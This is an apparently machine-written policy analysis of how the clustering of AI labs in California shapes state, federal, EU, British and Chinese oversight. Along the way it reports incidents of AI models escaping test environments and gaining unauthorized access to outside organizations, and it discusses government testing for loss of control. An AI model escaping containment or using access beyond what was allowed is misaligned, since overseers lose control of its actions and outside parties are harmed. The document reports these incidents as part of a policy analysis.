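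A ban on state laws about AI *development* would take away a power that few states have. California can require a San Francisco lab to report on its tests of a model that only the lab's own researchers use, but Ohio can't, so only California would lose power in this case. The ban would also block most of what California's November report recommends, including testing during training and a cap on recursive self-improvement. Washington state would lose the same kind of power over Microsoft. Texas could no longer write special rules for training runs at the data centers it hosts, though its general laws on land use and pollution would still apply.

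New York and Illinois would also lose their frontier laws, at least while the ban lasted. But those laws mostly reach labs through their customers, and the June draft would let both states keep regulating the products those customers use. California would keep the same powers over products as every other state but lose its extra power over research.

How much states could still regulate depends partly on where development ends and deployment begins. The June draft would spare state laws on activities that happen "upon or after" a model's deployment. A lab that lets thousands of its employees work with an unreleased model has arguably deployed it inside the company. If courts agreed, California could keep some of its rules on internal use, which it would lose if deployment meant release to outsiders. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers treat development, deployment and internal use separately,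 which suggests that its drafters noticed this ambiguity.

Under that bill, California would also lose its privileged access to information about the labs, because any state attorney general could opt in to receive the same incident reports and enforce the federal rules.

### One national rule or state experiments?

Supporters of a single national rule often point to competition with China. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, which opposes preemption, quotes the policy analysts Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who warned that a "growing patchwork of parochial regulatory policies" could undermine American innovation. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also want to avoid a patchwork, according to Congressman Jay Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). There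 is little evidence that differences between state frontier safety laws are costly, because the three such laws are so alike. A study cited by BusinessGhana found that 69% of the state AI laws adopted in 2025 put no requirements on developers.

A better argument for a national rule is that a lab trains one model for everyone, so a California rule about training affects people in the other 49 states, who can't vote there. Federal lawmakers are accountable to voters in every state, and a lab could not escape a federal rule by moving to Texas. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and nuclear-weapons experts that no state can match. The June draft would have raised the yearly budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, from $15 million to $100 million.

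Supporters of state laws think that letting states experiment matters more than having uniform rules when a technology changes this fast, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of their case. Congress has been slow to legislate. Representative Ted Lieu of California has introduced 67 bills to the House Science Committee since 2015, and one became law.

State laws have also shaped the federal bills. The June draft gave labs 15 days to report most incidents, as California does. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) cut this to 72 hours, the deadline in New York and Illinois. Its audit rules closely follow Illinois's, including the limits on auditors' note-taking. CSIS thinks the state laws could be a model for a federal one. If Congress had imposed the ten-year ban in 2025, it would have had none of these laws to borrow from.

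This argument is weaker for rules about research inside the labs. Fifty states can try out different rules on chatbots, but only California and Washington state can do much about unreleased models at the leading American labs. The result is closer to a single experiment, run mostly by California for the whole country. This also makes California more important as a backup, because no other state could step in if a federal agency ignored a danger in a San Francisco research building.

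Trahan's office says letting states enforce the federal rules solves this problem because the federal government would no longer be "a single point of failure". The FRONTIER Act solves it only partly. If the US attorney general sued a lab, a state could not sue over the same violations while that case was open, and a court would have to pause any suit the state had already filed. A weak federal case could therefore delay a strong state case. States also could not respond to a new danger by creating new legal duties. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the June draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling".

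A federal minimum that states could exceed would give every American some protection and keep California as a backup regulator, but rules could differ from state to state. This seems a small problem today because the state laws passed so far are nearly identical. It would grow if states began to impose incompatible requirements on the same model.

### Federal power over the labs themselves

The federal government can control a lab without preempting state law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1. Export rules can cover technology released to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as goods sent abroad, and Commerce can impose a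 license requirement on a single company by letter. A lab with foreign customers and foreign staff may find it hard to comply without taking a model offline for everyone. No state law in force gives officials comparable power to act without a judge.

Days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework", under which labs give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and according to an analysis in Lawfare, the result is a licensing system in practice. Labs have good reason to treat the framework as binding after what happened to Anthropic. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so the public can't easily judge how it works.

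The FRONTIER Act would both expand and limit federal power to restrict frontier models. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The Secretary would have to justify the order in writing, and the lab could contest it at a quick hearing and then in court. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through this procedure, so they could no longer use export controls for that purpose.

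The Pentagon has used its power as a customer against the same company. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defense work. It used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by 2 votes to 1. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk.

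Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. The company's location helped it only with the choice of court. People and companies can usually sue the federal government where they live or are based, which let Anthropic bring one case in San Francisco, its home city. Challenges under the other statute must be filed in Washington, wherever the company is based.

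## Could the labs leave California, and does the threat to leave work?

By early December 2026, none of the leading Bay Area labs appears to have moved its research staff out of California because of an AI law. Companies and politicians have warned of departures several times since 2024, and Elon Musk has moved the headquarters of some of his companies. A lab can move its charter, executives, researchers or computers, and each move would free it from different legal duties.

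### Four ways to leave

| What moves | What the lab would escape | What would still apply | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | The old state's rules on directors' duties and shareholders' rights | All of California's laws on AI, employment and consumers | SpaceX, from Delaware to Texas |
| Executives | Lawsuits in California over events elsewhere | SB 53, and lawsuits over research or sales in California | SpaceX, from the Los Angeles area to Texas |
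| Research staff | Location-based rules on research, California employment law, and easy access for the state's investigators | SB 53, for models the lab offers to Californians | None among the leading labs |
| Computing sites | California's rules on land use and pollution, and seizure by its police | SB 53, which counts training operations wherever they take place | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all have their largest sites in other states |

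Reincorporating elsewhere is the cheapest move and would achieve the least, because none of the ten leading developers is incorporated in California. Representative Zoe Lofgren overlooked this when she opposed SB 1047, warning in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) of a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. OpenAI was already incorporated in Delaware, and the bill would still have covered it.

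Lofgren's other, more serious warning was that a lab can escape a market-based rule by withholding its product, without moving any staff. She pointed out that Meta had recently decided not to release some advanced models in Europe. But withdrawing from a market loses revenue, and companies sometimes back down. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

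### What OpenAI threatened and what it did

On August 21, 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener that SB 1047 would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The letter did not say that OpenAI itself would leave. A Bloomberg article reprinted as NDTV's *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024) reported that the company had also paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty over regulation, citing an anonymous person familiar with its property plans. Wiener replied that the argument about people leaving "makes no sense" because the bill would apply to any company doing business in California.

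If there was a pause, it was short. OpenAI had subleased a 315,000-square-foot building in Mission Bay by September 23, according to The Real Deal's *OpenAI subleases 350K sf building in San Francisco’s Mission Bay* (2024). OpenAI may have expected Newsom's veto, which came six days later, but it committed to the space while the bill could still have become law.

A year later, while the California Attorney General was reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure, the company's executives discussed leaving the state as a "last-ditch" option, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by SFist (2025). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move (The Decoder, *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*). Moving the offices would not have ended the review, because the Attorney General's power did not depend on where OpenAI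 was based. But the state would have lost jobs and tax revenue.

Altman then told Attorney General Rob Bonta that OpenAI would stay and grow in California, an assurance the company could offer because it might have left. It was one of several assurances that helped win approval for the restructuring, according to the Journal's account as retold by Asianet Newsable.

It is harder to tell whether the talk of leaving also got OpenAI softer safety terms. Delaware's attorney general obtained largely the same terms, although OpenAI had no headquarters there to move. This suggests that the talk gained OpenAI little on safety. But the Delaware and California attorneys general worked together, so Delaware's terms don't show what California would have demanded without the threat.

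OpenAI's promise to stay in California is conditional. Its agreement with the state's Attorney General keeps both headquarters there, subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. Directors who concluded that the mission required a move could argue that the agreement allowed it. The Attorney General's office would get advance notice and could challenge the move in court, but the agreement gives it no explicit veto.

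The agreement also doesn't define "headquarters". OpenAI could keep its senior executives in San Francisco and move many of its researchers to Seattle without clearly breaking its promise. Only the introductory recitals say that the company will increase its hiring and office space in California, and they give no numbers.

### Musk's companies and the billionaire tax

Musk has completed several moves, but mostly of charters and headquarters. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin, Texas, in 2021, but opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023. SpaceX moved its charter from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge canceled Musk's pay package at Tesla. That summer he announced that SpaceX's headquarters would leave California too, citing a state law about schools and children's gender identity. He chartered xAI in Nevada in 2023 but based it in the Bay Area,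 and the AI business stayed in Palo Alto after SpaceX bought it.

None of these moves was a response to AI safety rules, and Musk supported SB 1047. The moves show that he is willing to leave a state over a political or legal dispute, and that he has kept engineers near Silicon Valley when the company's legal home was elsewhere.

California's proposed billionaire tax was linked to departures of people, not labs. Under Proposition 40, billionaires who lived in the state at the start of 2026 would have had to pay it 5% of their wealth, once. Voters rejected it in November by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hong, 2026, *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*). Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who relocated, gave about $102 million to the committee leading the opposition. Warnings of an exodus continued after the tax failed (Macias, 2026, *California faces one-two punch as voters reject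 wealth tax*).

Google did not follow Brin. Early in 2026, it took back nearly 2 million square feet of Silicon Valley offices that it had been trying to sublet, according to *This time, San Francisco's office boom is flowing south* (Neely, 2026). The company may have wanted the space for AI research, or to keep it from OpenAI, which had reportedly toured some of it. A founder's move does not change California's power over the company's laboratories.

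Newsom opposed the tax because he thought it would drive wealthy residents and their businesses away, so the fear of departures had some political influence. The vote is poor evidence of how much influence it had, because opponents of the tax spent $378.4 million on this and related measures, more than ten times what its supporters raised.

### What the labs did after SB 53

In January 2026, four months after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic took a 13-year lease on all 420,000 square feet of 300 Howard Street, SFist reported. The company plans to move its headquarters there in stages during 2027. It has also turned its 240,000-square-foot sublease at 500 Howard Street into a long-term lease with the owner, according to CoStar.

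Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, according to federal securities filings cited in *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026). These figures include employees everywhere, and only about half worked in the Bay Area in January 2026, so the growth does not mean that San Francisco gained more than 4,000 Anthropic jobs.

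Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, so it was never likely to leave because of the law. OpenAI is a better test because it wanted the state to accept compliance with federal or international rules instead. Since the signing, OpenAI has leased about 845,000 square feet in the Bay Area. The Real Deal (2026) reports 450,000 in Mountain View and about 280,000 in Mission Bay, and *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture* (Maxwell, 2026) reports another 115,000 in downtown San Francisco for its hardware business. However, OpenAI had already promised Bonta that it would expand in California, so the law was not the only influence on these decisions.

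The leases are good evidence that SB 53 did not drive the two companies out. They are much weaker evidence that a stricter law wouldn't, because SB 53 mostly requires documents and its fines are small.

A long lease would not stop a lab from leaving either. Anthropic's rent at 300 Howard is not public, but Neely gives average asking rents of $66 per square foot across San Francisco and $140 for the best space. At those rates, the building would cost between $28 million and $59 million a year, or roughly $360 million to $760 million over 13 years. Anthropic has raised far more than that and could sublet the space. For officials, the lease is better evidence of where the company expects to be than of whether it could afford to leave.

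### When would leaving pay?

Leaving makes financial sense for a lab only if

A > M + L

where *A* is the compliance cost it would avoid by leaving, *M* is the cost of moving, and *L* is the value of the local labor pool it would lose. *A* can be much smaller than the total cost of compliance, because a market-based rule still applies to a lab that moves and keeps selling in California.

The figures in this example are invented to show how the comparison works. Suppose a lab has 2,500 employees in the state. Moving costs $200,000 per employee, or $500 million, which is $100 million a year over five years. Some employees refuse to go and hiring becomes harder, which costs another $400 million a year. Leaving therefore costs $500 million a year.

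| Rule | Yearly cost of complying | Part that leaving would avoid | Yearly cost of leaving | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, mostly for models sold in California | $25 million | $5 million | $500 million | Stay |
| Expensive tests for every model sold in California | $1 billion | $0 | $500 million | Stay |
| Ban on developing larger models in California | $2 billion in lost business | $2 billion | $500 million | Leave |

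Under the disclosure law, leaving would cost the lab 100 times what it would save, so the lab would stay even if these estimates were badly wrong. The expensive tests might persuade it to stop selling in California, but moving its offices would not get it out of them. A threat to leave is therefore hard to believe over either rule, though it is credible over the ban.

A ban that covered only computers inside California would not affect this lab, which trains its models in other states. To affect the lab, a ban would have to cover the people in San Francisco who design and direct the training.

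Even then, the lab would not have to move everyone. If only 200 of its employees worked on the banned project, moving them would cost about $40 million a year at the same rates, and the lab would avoid the same $2 billion loss. The team would be less productive away from their colleagues, but the move would still save money even if it cost many times more. California would keep most of the jobs and tax revenue but lose direct oversight of the most dangerous work. The cap on recursive self-improvement in the state's November report carries this risk, unless other states or the federal government adopt a similar rule.

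Officials have to guess *L*, the value a lab places on local talent, and the lab has a reason to understate it. They may give in to a threat to leave even if they think the lab is unlikely to go. For example, a 5% chance of losing $2 billion a year in tax revenue would be an expected loss of $100 million a year, which officials might consider too much to risk for a modest disclosure rule.

### Slow drift

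Labs can also shift gradually by hiring more people elsewhere, but the comparison treats leaving as one decision. OpenAI added 223,000 square feet of offices in the Seattle area in February 2026, The Real Deal reported. Anthropic's new office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has room for 120 workstations, according to Banker & Tradesman. *New York City's Tech Labor Market Has Surpassed San Francisco* (Davis, 2026) reports that New York's technology workforce grew by 8.4% between 2022 and 2025 and overtook San Francisco's, which shrank amid layoffs.

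Those workforce figures cover all technology workers, but the trend among AI companies is the opposite. They accounted for 46% of US technology companies' demand for offices in mid-2026, and that demand had risen 85% in a year, Dina reported, much of it in San Francisco. The city was on course for 15.3 million square feet of new office leases in 2026, a level comparable to its 1996 peak, according to The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026). Much of the other growth is in Silicon Valley, where California has the same powers.

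A lab can also add employees in California while the state's share of its staff falls. If the Bay Area's share of Anthropic's staff had dropped from 52% in January to 40% in September, the number of employees there would still have risen from 1,300 to about 2,100.

Gradual expansion outside California matters more because it makes a later move easier. A lab with a large Seattle office already has managers, recruiters and secure rooms there, so it could transfer a sensitive project without signing a lease or making an announcement, and few outsiders would notice. There is little sign so far that labs are opening new offices to avoid regulation. New York has its own frontier AI law, and Massachusetts is considering one.

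### Tax dependence

A state that relies on an industry's taxes may weaken its rules before any company threatens to leave. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom about safety rules, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2025), began by noting that AI was "adding billions of dollars of revenue to the budget".

Most of the tax revenue at risk is income tax paid by the labs' employees. California taxes companies that operate in many states according to their sales in California, so moving a headquarters changes a company's tax bill very little. But the state taxes residents' salaries and gains from shares at rates of up to 13.3%. If the labs' Californian employees made $10 billion from their shares, the state could collect up to $1.3 billion. *Anthropic and OpenAI are going public* (Bowers, 2026) puts the two companies'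 combined valuation at about $1.8 trillion in June 2026, so the gains could be far larger than $10 billion. San Francisco would receive little of this tax directly, because California cities can't tax income.

The billionaire tax, Proposition 40, gives some idea of how officials weigh such losses. The state's Legislative Analyst estimated that it would raise tens of billions of dollars over several years and might reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year afterward, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). Economists disagreed sharply about whether the state would come out ahead. Newsom opposed the measure anyway, partly because he feared departures.

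The effect on AI safety rules is harder to detect, because a legislator who weakens a bill to protect tax revenue rarely admits it. California's dependence on tax revenue from the labs may help explain why SB 53 lost its audits and most of its fines. But New York, which had far less lab revenue to protect, also weakened its RAISE Act, so ordinary lobbying could account for much of the change in both states. Bonta also sued OpenAI in November 2026, even though the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and California stood to collect tax on its employees' gains.

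## How does oversight differ where labs cluster outside the United States?

Britain hosts a leading lab but has no law on frontier AI safety. The European Union has such a law but only one leading lab, Mistral in Paris. China has several labs and binding rules, though these mostly cover what chatbots tell the public. Comparing the three helps show what a government gains from having labs on its territory.

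### Britain

British law governs the contracts of Google DeepMind's staff in London, including their non-compete clauses, and British courts can order people there to hand over records. But no British law requires the lab to assess catastrophic risks, report incidents or get approval before releasing a model. In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Britain had no frontier-safety law that would have let it demand a report on the incident.

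The government relies instead on the AI Security Institute, part of its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It founded the institute in November 2023, when leading labs agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park to let governments test their models before release. The institute studies whether models can break into computer networks, escape human control or help people make biological or chemical weapons, and how easily users can get around the models' safeguards. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It can't compel a company to provide a model, so its access depends on agreements with each lab.

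Voluntary access can still be extensive. In December 2026, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute needed OpenAI's help to test the models with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't do. Britain got this access even though OpenAI has its headquarters elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale when the report came out, though OpenAI may have seen the results earlier.

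Hosting DeepMind has not guaranteed Britain early access to its models either. In August 2025, TIME reported that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it that March. The same month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge. Google said it was keeping its commitments. In December 2025, DeepMind and the institute agreed to do more safety research together and to share models and data for it, but the agreement does not let the institute delay a release.

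DeepMind's American parent further limits what Britain can do. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had since spent years asking for more legal independence, partly because they did not want a single corporation to control very powerful AI, and that Google had refused. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI research group in California. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, works in London but answers to Alphabet's chief executive in Mountain View. If British officials persuaded DeepMind's researchers to hold back a model, they might still have to persuade executives in Mountain View.

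Google's ownership also brings DeepMind within reach of the US government. According to CSIS, DeepMind has agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing office, evaluate its models before release. The export order of June 2026 blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's two strongest models. A similar order against Google could lock DeepMind's British researchers and the institute's testers out of a model running on American machines.

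The British government has promised an AI bill since 2024, when the Labour Party won the election after pledging "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ministers talked about making the labs' voluntary testing agreements binding, but The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced his own bill to create an AI authority, but such bills rarely pass without government support. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have introduced a frontier AI bill.

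### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", according to *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies outside the EU have to appoint a representative there. The strictest duties are for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. CSIS found that the EU also covers more kinds of harm than any US state law, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

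A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. Most leading Western labs signed the code, but Meta did not, according to Euronews (2026). Meta must still comply with the Act.

The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when a company's documents are not enough. In July, the Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for the model weights, the source code and every level of access the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators do.

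If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the European Commission can request safeguards. Under the Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can order a company to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

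Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million for companies with revenue below €500 million. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, so a fine based on the whole group's revenue could exceed $12 billion, about 12,000 times SB 53's maximum fine for a violation.

A lab can't avoid these penalties by keeping its staff in California. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". As with any market-based rule, a lab could still avoid the penalties by leaving the market.

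The labs' home government can also retaliate. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law, The Next Web reported. European officials therefore have to consider the risk of a trade dispute when they penalize an American lab, which they would not have to do with a French one.

### Britain tested Mythos first

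In the spring of 2026, both Britain and the EU wanted to examine Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The British institute was testing a preview version by April. The EU sought access for months before Anthropic agreed to share the model in June, according to The Next Web. Anthropic is based outside both jurisdictions, and neither could yet compel access. A Commission spokesperson told IAPP that the EU would make sure it got access if needed once its enforcement powers began in August.

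The institute's experience probably helped, since it had been testing frontier models for more than two years and the labs value its findings. The AI Office had about 140 staff earlier in 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe. Britain's closer intelligence ties with the United States may also have made Anthropic more comfortable sharing a model that could be used for cyberattacks. Labs may share more information with a tester that can't fine them. If so, the EU's new powers could make labs more cautious about volunteering information, even though those powers force labs to answer formal requests.

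### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission faced its first test over the summer's escapes. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission says its panel of scientific advisers held a special meeting on October 9 on loss of control and on models that help build their successors.

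Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. As of December 6, the European Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Among other things, the Commission wanted to know whether the models had hit any organizations based in the EU.

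After opening proceedings, the Commission would still have to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before it could fine either company. OpenAI could also argue about timing, because its models attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission had the power to fine anyone.

### Is a test inside the lab outside the law?

The companies' most important defense is likely to be Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. If a model escapes during such a test, a lawyer can argue that the Act did not yet apply to it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a product reaches the market.

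The same paragraph has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial outside a laboratory or simulation, meant to collect reliable data about a system. OpenAI's test reached Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI had intended it to stay in an isolated environment. An accidental escape fits the definition badly, even though it may be more dangerous than a planned trial.

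The Commission made a better argument when it told Soares that developers must manage systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this reading, a lab that sells a model in Europe must answer for how it handled that model's risks during development. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after an earlier escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code.

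Whether the exemption for testing before market release applies may depend on the model. According to The Next Web, one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was Sol, the company's flagship. The exemption would not cover Sol if it was already on sale in Europe, but it is much harder to overcome when a lab never sells a model there.

Labs also use unreleased models internally, for example to write code. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act covers much of this use. The Act applies when a company puts an AI *system* into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". A system is a model combined with the software and permissions that let it act, such as a coding agent. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, treats a company's model as on the market once the company builds it into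 a system and puts that system into service. On his reading, the underlying model could therefore come under the law when staff first use the agent.

There are two serious objections. First, the recitals help courts interpret the Act but can't override its articles, and the articles mention only "placing on the market" for models. Second, the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A separate provision exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, though Pistillo thinks research to improve a commercial product would not qualify. He calls the whole question open.

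If Pistillo is right, location matters even under the EU's market-based law. If Anthropic gave an unreleased coding agent only to its engineers in San Francisco, that would not be "own use in the Union". Giving it to staff in Dublin could be, and the Act might also apply if they used only the agent's output. The EU's claim over internal models is clearest at Mistral, which is not among the developers with the most computing power. SB 53 avoids much of this dispute because it explicitly covers internal use.

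### How hosting Mistral affected the AI Act

Reuters reported that in November 2023, during the final negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Mistral, then a few months old, was lobbying for lighter rules, with France's former digital minister Cédric O as an adviser. Germany had its own start-up, Aleph Alpha. The proposal failed, and the binding duties became law.

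Hosting even one promising lab, Mistral, seems to have made the French government more protective of the industry, much as the labs' economic weight affected California's SB 53. The rest of the EU had less to lose. But France also wanted Europe to depend less on American technology, which would have been a reason to help Mistral even if it had been based elsewhere in the EU.

### China's three kinds of control

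Besides the labs in Beijing and Hangzhou, China has MiniMax in Shanghai and Tencent in Shenzhen. National rules apply in all four cities, so a lab can't escape them by moving from one city to another.

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The company first tests its own model under a technical standard. It draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger set, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. The regulator's local office then reviews the filing and can test the model before sending the filing to the national office.

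Having the labs nearby makes these checks easier. In July 2024, the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Hangzhou AI company who said officials came to its office and carried out the audit in a conference room. But the officials were mainly checking for politically unacceptable answers. A 90% pass rate may be workable for that purpose, but it would be far too low for blocking instructions on making a biological weapon. National guidance from 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control but is not binding.

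City governments also finance the companies. Hangzhou announced vouchers worth up to 250 million yuan a year (about $35 million) to help companies pay for computing, and Shenzhen announced up to 500 million. Investors backed by Hangzhou's government put money into Zhipu, a Beijing lab, in 2025. Shanghai passed a law in 2022 that promotes AI and lets officials list minor violations that they will not punish.

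This creates a conflict of interest, which is stronger in some cities than in others. Beijing and Shanghai have the status of provinces, so their own cyberspace offices review filings first. For Hangzhou and Shenzhen, the provincial offices do this. The national regulator makes the final decision everywhere, which limits how far a city can favor a company it has funded. Competition between cities may therefore affect where labs grow more than whether their chatbots pass review.

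The third kind of control is on exports. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

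The filing rules control what the Chinese public can use, city funding influences where labs expand, and the export rules would limit what companies can send abroad. A powerful model that stays inside a lab in Hangzhou could fall outside both the filing and export rules. The 2023 measures exempt research that companies don't offer to the public in mainland China, much as the EU exempts testing before release. The Chinese government could still intervene under its broad security laws, and few Chinese companies would refuse an informal request from officials.

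### Comparing the governments

| Place | Leading labs present | Binding law on frontier AI | Access before release | Ability to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Google DeepMind | None | By agreement with each lab | No power specific to frontier AI |
| European Union | Mistral | AI Act | Commission can demand it, but lawyers dispute whether this covers models not yet on the market | Commission can order a model off the EU market in urgent cases |
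| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | Filing rules, mainly about content | Officials can test services before launch | Regulator can keep a service from the mainland public |
| United States (federal) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Microsoft | No general statute | Voluntary agreements with five labs | Export controls can force a withdrawal |
| California | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | SB 53 | None required; large labs send summaries of risks from internal use | Only through a court |

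A government that hosts a lab still has to pass a law to gain legal power over the lab's releases, as Britain's experience shows. The EU has shown that a government can write strong rules for products made by companies based elsewhere. These findings don't depend much on the details of the table, but they concern models that a lab sells or is preparing to sell. For models that stay inside the company, the host government has the best legal basis for acting, though California is the only one of the five jurisdictions with a law that explicitly requires labs to report on them.

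Brexit changed the law that applies in London without moving DeepMind. If Britain were still in the EU, DeepMind's use of an unreleased model by its London staff could count as "own use in the Union", and the European Commission would have an argument for regulating it. Under current law, the Commission has a claim to regulate the Gemini models that Google sells in Europe, but a much weaker claim to regulate models that only the London researchers use. Britain could fill that gap with its own statute but has chosen not to.

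Other differences are harder to separate from location. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 69 million, so leaving the EU market would cost a lab much more than leaving Britain's. Britain may have delayed its bill more because of its relationship with Washington than because of DeepMind's presence. China's power over its labs comes partly from a political system in which companies rarely challenge the government in court, and China would probably have that power even if all its labs were in one city. In early December 2026, the EU had held its enforcement powers for only four months and had not yet used them to fine a lab or block a model.

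## Does clustering make the labs easier to attack, spy on or disrupt?

Clustering adds most to the danger from earthquakes, because a large one in the Bay Area could disrupt four leading labs at once. It adds less to the danger of violence, since attackers can travel. Its effect on theft is the hardest to measure. Hackers on another continent can try to copy a model, but foreign recruiters looking for insiders can find staff from several labs in one city.

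### Threats to staff and offices

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after learning of a possible attack. According to an internal message, a man who had been associated with Stop AI, a group that campaigns against advanced AI development, wanted to hurt employees. Police also received an emergency call that morning about a man making threats near the offices. No attack appears to have followed.

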